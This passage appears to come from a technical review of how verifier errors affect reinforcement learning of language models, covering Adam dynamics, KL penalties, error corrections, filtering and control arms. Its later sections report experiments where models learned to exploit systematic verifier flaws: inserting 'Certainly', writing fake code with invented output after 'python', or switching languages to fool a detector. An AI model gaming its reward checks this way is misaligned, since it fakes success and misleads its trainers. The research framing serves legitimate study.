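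The gradient norm can even rise when rewards are noisier. With groups of eight responses at 90% success, 57% of clean groups and 92% of noisy groups contribute a gradient, which makes the noise in the gradient about 27% larger at the noisy level. This assumes that the gradient of a response's log-probability has about the same norm for good and bad responses. An experimenter who took a higher norm as a sign of faster learning would wrongly conclude that learning is faster with noisy rewards.

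The loss is equivalent to using a smaller batch. Averaging reduces noise by the square root of the number of responses, so a batch of 256 noisily graded responses has about the same signal-to-noise ratio as 127 clean ones at a 50% success rate and 57 at 90%.

Noise has a similar effect in supervised learning. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added randomly labelled images to sets of correctly labelled ones. On handwritten digits, a network was still over 90% accurate with 100 random labels for every correct one. They suggest that the gradients from random labels roughly cancel within a batch while those from correct labels add up, so noise reduces the "effective batch size". Larger batches made the network more robust, which supports this explanation. When they simulated an infinite batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

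If noise shrinks the signal to 0.7 of its original size, dividing the learning rate by 0.7 may not be the right correction. Rolnick and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell as noise increased, and that the best rate for clean labels became unstable once they added noise. A weaker signal is a reason to raise the learning rate, but a noisier gradient is a reason to lower it. Their experiments can't settle which matters more in reinforcement learning, because they trained classifiers and added bad labels to a fixed number of good ones.

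### What Adam does with a weaker signal

Most training programs do not apply the gradient directly. They use an optimizer called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight: one of its gradient, m, and one of its squared gradient, v. It moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. Because the average of a square equals the squared mean plus the variance, v is roughly m² + s², where s is the standard deviation of that weight's gradient from batch to batch. Apart from its direction along the gradient, which depends on the training program's sign convention, the step is therefore

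learning rate × sign(m) / √(1 + s²/m²)

*Dissecting Adam* (Balles and Hennig, 2018) described Adam in this way. Treating v − m² as a variance assumes that the distribution of gradients changes little over the steps being averaged. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) shows that the variance interpretation is exact only if both averages decay at the same rate and one ignores a tiny constant that Adam adds to the denominator. Many recipes use different rates (*Rate or Fate?* uses 0.9 and 0.999), so for them the formula is a good guide but not exact.

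The strength of the reward signal can still matter under Adam, even though the size of m appears only in proportion to s. It hardly matters when an experimenter multiplies every reward by a constant. GRPO's division by σ already cancels the constant. In variants without that division, m and s grow together, so Adam cancels it. The exceptions are the tiny constant in the denominator and any KL penalty, whose gradient doesn't grow with the rewards and so loses relative weight.

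Verifier errors, by contrast, shrink m and leave s about the same. If m falls to 0.7 of its clean value, the average step changes as follows.

| Clean noise-to-signal ratio, s/m | Clean step | Noisy step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0995 | 0.0698 | −30% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.573 | −19% |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.814 | −9% |

When noise dominates, the step, in units of the learning rate, is close to m/s and falls almost in proportion to J. When the signal dominates, Adam already takes nearly its largest possible step for that weight, so a weaker signal makes little difference to the step.

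Reinforcement learning on language models is probably much closer to the first row for most weights, because a single reward of 0 or 1 is used to assign credit to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Larger batches lower the ratio, but reducing it from 10 to 0.5 would take a batch 400 times as large. Two labs with identical verifiers but very different batch sizes could therefore correctly measure different slowdowns.

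Balles and Hennig also give a formula, assuming Gaussian noise, for how often one batch's gradient has the right sign for a given weight. At a ratio of 10, the sign is right 54.0% of the time with clean rewards and 52.8% with noisy ones. Learning here depends on accumulating a very small advantage over chance, and the reward errors remove 30% of it.

The weights nonetheless move almost as far in each update. The table gives the average step, in which random movements cancel, but any single step is mostly random. With a decay rate of 0.9 for m and independent batches, the typical step size at a ratio of 10 is 0.249 with clean rewards and 0.239 with noisy ones, a fall of only 4%. Logging how much the weights change per update would therefore not reveal the slowdown, and neither does the gradient norm. Noisier rewards lower the effective learning rate, the average distance one update moves the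 model towards higher intended reward.

Adam also removes most of the benefit that small groups appeared to give the noisy level. At 90% success with groups of eight, the useful gradient is 0.60 of its clean value, but the noise is 1.27 times as large. When noise dominates, Adam's average step depends on the ratio of the two, and 0.60 divided by 1.27 is 0.47, the same as for large groups. Unanimous groups shrink both the signal and the noise of the clean run, much like multiplying its rewards by a constant, which Adam cancels. The cancellation is less exact when a batch mixes easy and hard prompts, because Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch rather than of each prompt.

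### The case that noise changes only the speed

*Rate or Fate?* turns the weaker signal into a prediction about whole training runs. In its simplest version, the model either gives a good response, with probability p, or a bad one. The paper averages over the randomness of sampling and treats updates as continuous time, t. With learning rate η, the success rate then changes at the rate

dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

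One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the model learns most from a prompt when its attempts are split between good and bad. The other appears because the update changes the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and a given change in log-odds moves the probability most when p is near 50%.

Everything in the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the success rate rises or falls. If J stays positive, the success rate climbs towards 100%, and according to this argument, noise in the verifier affects only how fast it climbs. If J is zero, the model drifts with no tendency to improve, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

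Noisy rewards slow learning by a factor that changes during training, because the noise affects σ as well as J. Solving the equation for a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 shows that going from 10% to 50% success takes 1.5 times as many updates as with clean rewards, going from 50% to 90% takes 1.7 times as many, and going from 90% to 99% takes 3.9 times as many. The paper summarizes the slowdown as a factor of 1/J, which is 1.4 in this case. Lengthening the noisy schedule by one fixed factor therefore cannot keep the two copies at the same success rate throughout training.

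Noisier rewards can also delay the loss of variety in a model's solutions. When the model has several correct ways to solve a problem, the equations in *Rate or Fate?* predict that GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever was most common at the start, at a speed that also depends on J/σ. A run with noisy rewards could therefore look more varied than a clean one after the same number of updates only because it is at an earlier stage of the same process.

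The paper reports a test of the theory in which a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 updates, with eight rollouts per problem, no KL penalty and five runs per condition. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table's last column is a rough calculation from the equation above, with η set so that the equation reproduces the clean run, and with every problem treated as equally hard.

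| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final score | Score the equation gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | (used to set η) |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | 14.3% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 12.4% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, and the equation predicts the scores well for both conditions at J = 0.3. Its prediction is too low at J = 0.7, perhaps because real problems vary in difficulty and the model learns fastest on those of medium difficulty, where this verifier does less damage.

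At J = −0.1 the equation fails badly. It predicts that a verifier this slightly misleading would lower the model's score by less than half a point, but the model lost nearly all of its ability. The paper suggests, as a partial explanation, that the model may write longer responses as it gets worse. Responses that hit the token limit automatically receive zero, and these extra false negatives would push J down further. Whatever the cause, a verifier near J = 0 is more dangerous than the equation implies.

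At J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. The paper connects this with its result that error falls as 1/t² when there are no false negatives and as 1/t when there are some. That result cannot explain the difference, because it applies late in training and predicts that error falls faster in the condition that did worse.

J/σ at the start of training explains the difference better. At a success rate of 13%, a verifier that makes only false negatives rewards 4% of responses, and σ is 0.19. A verifier that makes only false positives rewards 74% of them, and σ is 0.44. J is the same for both, so J/σ is 2.3 times as large for the first verifier. Groups of eight weaken this advantage in the raw gradient, but Adam restores it when noise dominates. By symmetry, the advantage should reverse for a model that already solves 87% of its problems. False positives may therefore be more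 harmful than false negatives only when errors are random and the task is hard, and the paper did not test an easy task.

The experiment gives more evidence about learning speed than about final performance, because every condition with J above zero was still improving at the last update. The paper makes no claim about where the curves would have ended.

### The case that noise also lowers the endpoint

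El Mansouri and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that when rewards are noisy, training with a KL penalty settles at a strictly lower success rate, no matter how long it runs.

The reason is easiest to see in Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by σ. Training stops changing the model when the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty towards the reference model. If the reference model succeeds with probability p_ref, the balance lies at

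log-odds(p) = log-odds(p_ref) + J/β

where β is the strength of the penalty. (In ordinary GRPO, J/σ takes the place of J.) Noise weakens the first pull but not the second. With a reference success rate of 50% and β = 0.5, clean rewards lead to 88% and rewards with J = 0.7 lead to 80%. More updates cannot close this gap, because both runs have already reached their endpoints.

*Rate or Fate?* is consistent with this, since it finds that any KL penalty creates an endpoint below 100% that depends on J. The two papers reach different conclusions largely because one sets the penalty to zero and the other does not.

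El Mansouri and colleagues also measured the damage by training five models with Dr. GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems for ten epochs, with β set to 0.01.

| Model | Problems | Clean | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Grade-school | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Grade-school | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Competition | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Competition | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
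| Qwen3-4B | Competition | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

Many of these losses are large, but their theorem cannot explain them. With a penalty as weak as β = 0.01, a verifier with J = 0.3 shifts the endpoint by 30 units of log-odds, and 5 units are enough to take a model from 50% to over 99%. Even at J = 0.1, their noisiest setting, the shift is 10 units, enough to go from 50% to 99.995%. On this idealized account, the clean and noisy endpoints are both practically perfect, and the difference between them is too small to measure. The theorem is correct about the direction of the effect, but the lost points must have another source.

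The fixed training budget is the most likely explanation for the lower scores at noisy levels. Every level gets the same number of updates in ten epochs, so a model that learns more slowly will be further from its endpoint when training stops. The scores after ten epochs do not show whether the noisy runs had finished improving. *Rate or Fate?* also found lower scores at its noisy levels, and interpreted them as the result of unfinished runs.

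The lack of clipping is another possible cause. PPO and GRPO normally use clipping to limit how much one round of updates can gain from changing a response's probability, usually by ignoring changes beyond about 20%. El Mansouri and colleagues removed this limit in their main experiments, so a wrongly rewarded response could cause an unusually large change in the model. According to a calculation in *Rate or Fate?*, clipping has no first-order effect when updates are small, which suggests that it matters mainly by preventing occasional large ones.

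In a separate 50-step test on Llama-3.2-1B, standard clipping raised scores under noisy rewards from 51.3% to 57.0% at J = 0.7 and from 41.8% to 48.5% at J = 0.3. Gupta and Joshi conclude that part of the reported harm from noise may be due to the missing clipping. This is plausible, but the test included no clean runs, so clipping may have helped clean training just as much. Very tight clipping lowered the noisy scores. With standard clipping, more noise still led to a lower score after 50 steps, as slower learning would.

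At J = 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27, on the same problems with the same error rates. Neither a budget nor a missing limit explains why the models differ so much. The runs used a fixed random seed, so some of the difference may be luck, but probably not all of it. Knowing J alone is therefore not enough to predict how much a particular model will lose.

The other evidence that Gupta and Joshi collected mostly suggests that noise changes the speed of learning. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test although the verifier gave reversed rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% for the clean run. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. That noise level corresponds to a J of 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. The delayed runs in Egashira and colleagues'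 experiments also suggest a change of speed, except for one model that finished lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

One possible reason for the exceptions is that the simple equation describes only the average path of training, while real updates use small samples and therefore wander. *Rate or Fate?* compares this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. It also notes that a model cannot learn from a kind of solution it never produces. If the signal is weak, a correct but rare approach could disappear by chance before the reward has made it common, and later training would have nothing to reinforce. Noise would then change the outcome of the run even with J above zero and no KL penalty. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but it would fit a result in which some models tolerate heavy noise and others collapse.

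The argument that noisy rewards slow learning without changing its eventual outcome also applies only to random errors. Egashira and colleagues find that training may plateau or collapse when errors depend on something the model can learn to produce, and extra updates can then make performance worse.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of incorrect answer keys grew, with measurable losses at 20–30% and no safe threshold. With every answer key incorrect, the final score was 8.6 points below the clean run on one standard mathematics test and 11.4 points below on a harder one. But Gupta and Joshi point out that the incorrect keys were the model's own wrong answers, so the verifier consistently rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. Random flips don't favour any particular mistake, so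 these lower final scores don't contradict the claim that random errors mainly slow learning.

In the same experiments, responses became shorter as the share of wrong annotations rose. Changing only the rewards can therefore also leave a noisy run with fewer generated tokens than a clean one after the same number of updates.

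## Controls for differences in reward noise and variance

A same-training comparison has to compensate for the weaker learning signal at the noisy level. The experimenter can change how advantages are computed from rewards, the number of episodes per update, the learning rate or the KL penalty. Each adjustment equalizes one quantity but leaves others unequal.

The examples below use the same verifier, with a false-positive rate *a* of 0.1 and a false-negative rate *b* of 0.2. Its errors shrink the difference between the average advantages of good and bad responses. The fraction of that difference that remains, called the "relative gap", is 0.70 when the model solves half of its tasks and 0.47 when it solves 90%.

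### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO applies the first control by default, dividing each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation σ. Experimenters can instead compute σ across the whole batch or use a constant measured in a pilot run.

Group normalization gives each prompt's advantages a variance of 1 under any verifier, but it does not equalize the share of that variance that comes from real differences between responses. With the example verifier, that share drops to 3% at a success rate of 99%.

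Suppose a model cannot solve a prompt. Under a clean verifier, all eight attempts get a reward of zero and the group has no effect. If a noisy verifier accepts one of the wrong answers, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, just as if it were correct. Without the division by σ, the advantages would be +0.875 and −0.125.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a study of agents trained on multi-turn tasks, derive a lower limit on the resulting error. If a training program estimates a prompt's normalized gradient from K rollouts, the mean squared error is at least

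(1/K) × (σ²_noise / σ²) × E‖s‖²

where σ²_noise is the variance that noise adds to the reward, σ² is the prompt's total reward variance, s is the gradient of a rollout's log-probability and E is the average over rollouts. They conclude that prompts with little reward variance get disproportionately noisy updates. The amplification has a ceiling, however, because noise is part of the total variance and the ratio cannot exceed 1. Normalization brings the noise on uninformative prompts up to the level of other prompts, but no further.

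Their measurements fit this account. When they sorted prompts by reward variance, the gradient from the task reward stayed substantial even where the variance was close to zero and the rewards carried almost no information. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a box-pushing puzzle, using only a quarter of the prompts at each step. The model solved 21.1% of puzzles when trained on the quarter with the highest reward variance and 11.0% when trained on the quarter with the lowest. Low-variance prompts are often ones that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, so it may learn little from them for other reasons too.

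The problem is worse when a verifier gives graded scores, as many language-model judges do. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text game. Success earned 10 points, and correctly predicting the next observation earned a small extra reward with a coefficient of 0.1. When every attempt in a group failed, little besides the extra reward varied, and dividing by σ magnified that variation into advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9. Cutting the coefficient tenfold made no difference, because the division cancels it. The agents learned to predict observations very well but stopped completing tasks. Removing only the division by σ brought success back to 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% from ordinary training without the extra reward. A judge whose scores for wrong answers differ by a few hundredths could do similar damage.

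Dropping group normalization can hurt performance, though. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that, in a simplified model, a prompt's reward variance limits how sharply its success rate can curve as the weights change. Dividing by σ therefore takes larger steps on prompts where they are safer. In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, group normalization beat both batch-wide normalization and no normalization. After 300 iterations, it led training without normalization by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the final results of the three schemes were too close to distinguish.

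Their argument assumes that the reward is always correct. Under a clean verifier, σ falls from 0.50 to 0.10 as a prompt's success rate rises from 50% to 99%, so group normalization adjusts step sizes over a fivefold range. Under the noisy example verifier, σ falls only from 0.50 to 0.41, so the same setting barely adapts to individual prompts.

Dividing every advantage at both levels by one shared constant removes this difference. The raw signal at the noisy level is then 0.70 of that at the clean level for every success rate. Learning is still slower at the noisy level, because the noisy rewards now have a larger spread on easy prompts and Adam's step size depends on the ratio of signal to noise. For prompts solved 90% of the time, the average step is about 0.47 of that at the clean level. Using a separate constant for each level would not help, since Adam largely cancels constant factors.

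### Correcting for known error rates

If the experimenter knows the error rates, she can build them into the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* derives two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces each observed reward with

(observed reward − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With the example verifier, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.143. The verifier accepts 80% of good responses, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. It accepts 10% of bad responses, so their average reward is 0. Individual rewards are still wrong, but the averages match the clean rewards.

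The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, *b*. It weights the gradient of each response's log-probability by *b* if the verifier accepted the response and by *b* − 1 if not, here +0.2 and −0.8. These weights average zero for good responses and −0.7 for bad ones. Lowering the probability of bad responses raises that of good ones, so the expected update has the same direction as the clean gradient and 0.7 times its length.

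Neither correction has any effect if group normalization follows it. Both only shift and rescale the observed rewards, and normalization undoes this by subtracting the group mean and dividing by σ. For example, the backward correction turns observed rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 into 1.286, −0.143, −0.143, −0.143, but normalizing either set gives advantages of +1.73 for the first sample and −0.58 for each of the others. The paper therefore uses the corrected values instead of group-normalized advantages. It allows a baseline for the backward correction and a fixed or slowly changing scale for both, but no division by the current group's σ.

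Egashira and colleagues remark that the correction effectively changes the learning rate. If they are right, at least part of the apparent harm from uncorrected noise was slower learning. The algebra supports them for plain gradient ascent with a baseline and no division by σ. In that case, the backward correction multiplies every advantage by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which is equivalent to raising the learning rate by the same factor. This returns the signal to its clean value but also increases the noise by that factor.

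The experiments are harder to explain this way because they used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which cancels a constant factor in the gradient. The more important change may be that the corrected runs no longer divided by the group's σ. At 50% success, the average advantages of good and bad responses differ by 1.41 under ordinary GRPO with these noisy rewards, but by 1 under the backward correction with a scale of 1. The correction can therefore make the gradient smaller than it is under ordinary GRPO.

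Slower learning also cannot explain the worst results of uncorrected training, because a model that had only learned more slowly would have stayed close to its starting scores. In a test where the false-negative rate depended on the format of the answer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 17.6% after uncorrected noisy training. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. In another comparison, uncorrected noise lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score on a general knowledge test from 60.7% to 50.0%, while clean and corrected training left it almost unchanged.

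The corrections cannot identify which of the verifier's verdicts were wrong, since they use the same verdicts as the uncorrected run and add only one or two constants. Their benefit must therefore come from how the training program handles the rewards, through normalization, step size or the balance with the KL penalty. Much of the measured harm thus seems to have been avoidable without a better verifier. The experiments with artificial noise compared the untrained model, clean rewards, uncorrected noisy rewards and the two corrections. An extra run with uncorrected noisy rewards and no division by σ would have shown how much of the benefit came from removing the division alone.

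Even a perfect correction leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. The correction also assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is good. If the verifier is more likely to accept certain wording, the correction leaves a bias that depends on how strongly the verifier's errors vary with wording. The test with format-dependent errors covers only part of this problem. Its false-positive rate was the same for every format, so the model could learn to avoid false negatives but not to trigger false positives.

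### Larger batches, more updates and higher learning rates

The experimenter can restore the signal-to-noise ratio by averaging over more episodes per update. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so restoring it from 0.70 of its baseline value takes 1/0.70², or about 2.0 times as many episodes, and restoring it from 0.47 takes about 4.5 times as many. Adam scales its steps by this ratio, so the larger batch also restores the average step without a change to the learning rate. Under plain gradient ascent, the larger batch only reduces the noise, and the experimenter would also have to raise the learning rate to restore the rate of progress.

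A cheaper option is to keep the batch and raise the learning rate, to 1.43 times its old value for a gap of 0.70. This restores the average progress per update but also enlarges the random part of every step. Wang and colleagues give a simple formula for what random steps add up to. After T independent updates with no useful direction, the expected squared distance from the starting weights is

η² × T × v

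where η is the learning rate and v the average squared length of the noise. Raising the learning rate by 1.43 doubles this distance. Making 1.43 times as many updates at the old learning rate restores the same total progress and raises it by only 1.43.

The table compares the three adjustments when noise dominates the gradient. Each figure is a multiple of the clean level's value, given first for a relative gap of 0.70 and then for 0.47.

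| Change at the noisy level | Episodes | Updates | Squared random drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | 2.0 / 4.5 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| More updates | 1.4 / 2.1 | 1.4 / 2.1 | 1.4 / 2.1 |
| Higher learning rate | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2.0 / 4.5 |

The number of episodes multiplied by the squared drift is the same in every row, about 2.0 for the first gap and 4.5 for the second. Each of these adjustments for verifier noise either requires extra episodes or allows extra random drift.

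Which drawback matters more depends on the behaviour under study. Doubling the number of episodes gives the model twice as many chances to find a loophole, which is a serious problem in an experiment on reward hacking. Random drift can erode abilities unrelated to the task and may make training unstable. Rolnick and colleagues' image classifiers needed lower learning rates as label noise increased, which is a reason not to rely on the last row for large corrections.

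A larger batch can contain more prompts or more rollouts per prompt. Adding prompts is usually cleaner, because adding rollouts also reduces how often all the rewards in a group are identical. However, adding prompts makes the noisy run go through the prompt set faster, so the experimenter needs enough prompts to avoid repeating them in that run alone.

No single batch-size multiple offsets verifier noise for a whole run, because the multiple needed changes with the model's success rate. With the example verifier, matching the signal-to-noise ratio of clean rewards takes 3.2 times as many episodes when the model solves 10% of its tasks, 2.0 times at 50%, 4.5 times at 90% and about 34 times at 99%. The experimenter can raise the batch size in stages, at success rates fixed in advance, or choose one multiple for the range she expects and accept a mismatch at both ends. Near 99%, matching probably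 takes too many episodes to be practical, so it makes sense to end the comparison earlier.

### Rescaling the KL penalty

Verifier errors weaken the reward relative to the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues saw the same imbalance on prompts where the reward gradient was weak. The combined gradient from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output was about equally strong at every level of reward variance, so it made up a larger share of the update on those prompts.

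At a relative gap of 0.70, a beta of 0.04 acts like a beta of 0.057 (0.04/0.70) at the clean level. To restore the balance, the experimenter multiplies beta by the relative gap, which gives 0.028 at a gap of 0.70 and 0.019 at a gap of 0.47. She should use the gap at the success rate where she expects the run to level off, because the penalty mainly affects where training settles. Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ, so the factor is J at every success rate and a single value of beta works throughout.

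In the earlier example with a beta of 0.5, lowering beta to 0.35 at the noisy level raises that level's endpoint from 80% to 88%, which matches the clean level. With a beta of 0.04, the same idealized calculation puts both endpoints so close to 100% that rescaling beta makes no visible difference. The adjustment is therefore worth making mainly when the penalty is strong.

Rescaling beta does not speed up learning. Raising the learning rate strengthens the pulls of the reward and the penalty equally, so it does not restore the balance between them. A weaker penalty also restrains random drift less, even though the noise is no smaller. Setting beta to zero in both runs, as *Rate or Fate?* does, avoids the mismatch but removes the penalty's restraint on drift.

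### Filtering groups with identical rewards

Many training programs discard groups in which every rollout earned the same reward. This filter affects clean and noisy runs very differently. The next table shows the share of groups of eight rollouts that pass it.

| Success rate | Clean verifier | *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 62% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% |
| 98% | 15% | 85% |

At a 2% success rate, the noisy run keeps four times as many groups as the clean one, but 78% of the groups it keeps contain no correct response. Rewards within these groups differ only because the verifier accepted some wrong answers.

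The effect on the budgets depends on how the program handles discarded groups. Some programs keep sampling until the batch is full. To collect 64 usable groups at a 2% success rate, the clean run must generate about 3,430 rollouts and the noisy run about 825. After the same number of updates, the clean run has used over four times as much generation compute and had over four times as many chances to discover a rare behaviour. Other programs leave the gaps unfilled. Both runs then generate 512 rollouts per update, but the clean run averages its gradient over about 10 groups and the noisy run over about 40.

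Filtering can remove a large share of the samples. Wang and colleagues discarded uniform groups and also kept only the prompts with the highest reward variance, which left an average of 50.6 out of 128 rollouts in each update on the box-pushing puzzle. The filter usually improved results, but in a navigation game its advantage disappeared once 80% or more of the moves were random, because high reward variance no longer indicated that a prompt was useful for training. Wang used a filter that removed groups in which every attempt failed, and it discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples in a single step.

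Stopping rules based on reward variance have a similar bias. Wang and colleagues end a run when the variance stays below 10% of its initial value for five iterations. With a clean pass-or-fail reward that starts at 50% success, the variance falls below that threshold when the model solves about 97% of its tasks. Under the example verifier it never does, because even a perfect model's rewards have a variance of 0.16, nearly two thirds of the initial value.

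The simplest remedy is to turn the filter off in both runs. Uniform groups then stay in the batch with advantages of zero, and both runs have equal numbers of rollouts and updates. The noisy run still has more groups with non-zero advantages, so it's worth logging how many there are. Filtering both runs by an uncorrupted grader's verdicts would also bring the counts closer, but it would give the noisy run information that a developer with a weak verifier wouldn't have.

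### Errors that follow a pattern

The adjustments above deal with random errors, but a weak verifier's errors are usually systematic. Egashira and colleagues tested how much this matters, using sums of three to six decimal numbers such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. This task has an exact grader, so they could add errors of their own design and still track each model's true performance.

Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B were trained for 500 updates with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each update used four attempts at each of 64 new problems. Both models began with a success rate of about 20% and, at the difficulty used, reached about 90% with clean training. The table gives the final accuracy on 500 new problems and the paper's description of how training went.

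| What the verifier got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% | Clean |
| Accepted 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% | Delay |
| Accepted 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejected 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% | Delay |
| Rejected 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
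| Rejected right answers that used a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Besides the delays described earlier, the table lists plateaus, where performance rises but stops well short of the clean result, and collapses, where true performance falls. The pattern held when the main conditions were repeated with three seeds, and also in a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model trained for only 250 updates, and its delayed runs trailed the clean one by more, as one would expect from runs that stopped before they had caught up.

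Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. The false-negative rate soon fell and performance then improved, even though J was initially close to zero, which would have implied almost no learning.

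False positives had the opposite effect because the models learned to produce whatever triggered them. When the verifier accepted nearly correct answers, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every attempt then earned a reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled.

Whether a run stalled or collapsed depended on what came with the trigger. Models that learned to say "Certainly" mostly put the word in front of sound reasoning. Models that learned to say "python" wrote imitation code and then invented its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the "conditional advantage" of a trigger, which is the average advantage, under the exact grader, of the responses that contain it. They tested it in about 60 further OLMo runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four illustrate the pattern:

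| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A common phrase that went with worse answers led to collapse, but a rare phrase of the same kind disappeared before the model could exploit it, and training proceeded almost as if the verifier were clean. An experimenter who can guess the trigger can measure its frequency and conditional advantage before training.

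These extra runs were also limited to 300 updates and four hours. Eighteen ran out of time, one after only 186 updates, because some collapsing models wrote very long responses. A time limit can therefore leave failing runs with the fewest updates.

Some plateaus came from a shortage of informative updates. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact grader for one step in ten, runs that would have stalled kept improving and looked only delayed. The weak verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1 in most cases, so the models learned almost nothing from its steps and improved mainly through the exact ones. But one exact step in ten only slowed the "python" collapse, and preventing it required one in two.

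### A random-error arm at the same rates

These results show that systematic errors can do more harm than random ones, but not how much of the extra harm comes from the pattern of errors, because the conditions also differed in the amount of error. The random error rates stayed at 20% or 50%, while some systematic false-positive rates rose to nearly 100%.

An experimenter can separate the effect of a weak verifier's error rates from the effect of which responses it gets wrong by adding a training arm with random errors at the same rates. In this arm, an exact grader scores each rollout, and the program then flips the verdict at random, with probability *a* for bad responses and *b* for good ones. In a hypothetical experiment, hacking might reach 60% with clean rewards, 45% with matched random errors and 70% with the weak verifier. The fall from 60% to 45% is the effect of random errors at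 those rates, including slower learning, and the rise from 45% to 70% is the effect of which responses the weak verifier gets wrong.

Wang ran a control of this kind by replacing the prediction reward with a random signal that had the same variance at each step but that the agent could not influence. Success ended at 23.4%, compared with 49.5% in ordinary training and 1.0% with the real prediction reward. Roughly half of the drop in success therefore appeared with noise alone, and the rest required a signal that the agent could learn to exploit. This split is approximate because the figures come from single runs.

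The experimenter can fix the error rates in the random-error arm at the values she measures for the weak verifier before training. The comparison then includes every effect of the weak verifier's error pattern, including any rise in its error rate as the model learns to trigger mistakes. Alternatively, she can record the weak verifier's error rates throughout its run and use the same rates at each corresponding update in the random-error arm. The comparison then shows only whether it matters which responses the errors favour.

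Replaying the run's error rates in the control arm, rather than keeping the initial rates, can reverse the conclusion. In the run that accepted nearly correct answers, the false-positive rate approached 1. A replayed arm would also receive almost no signal and would probably stall, so the pattern of errors would seem not to matter. An arm with the initial rates would probably keep improving, so the pattern would seem to explain the whole plateau. Both conclusions would be correct, but they answer different questions. For the "python" verifier, even a replayed arm should avoid most of the collapse, because random errors don't favour invented code.

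Experimental arms with the same verifier error rate can still differ in reward noise, because the share of reward variance that comes from errors depends on the success rate. That share will diverge between arms if one model improves faster. Real verifiers also tend to repeat a mistake across all attempts at the same prompt. Plesner and colleagues' results suggest that these shared errors may do less harm than independent ones, so matching error rates prompt by prompt, or at least within bands of difficulty, is safer.

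### Why the rates need re-estimating

A verifier's error rate depends on the model whose answers it checks. The rule that accepted any answer containing "python" ruined both base models but had no effect on an instruction-tuned model that never wrote the word. Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of wrong values that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true answer. The verifier then made fewer errors at the start of training, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. A verifier with a lower initial error rate can therefore lead to worse training.

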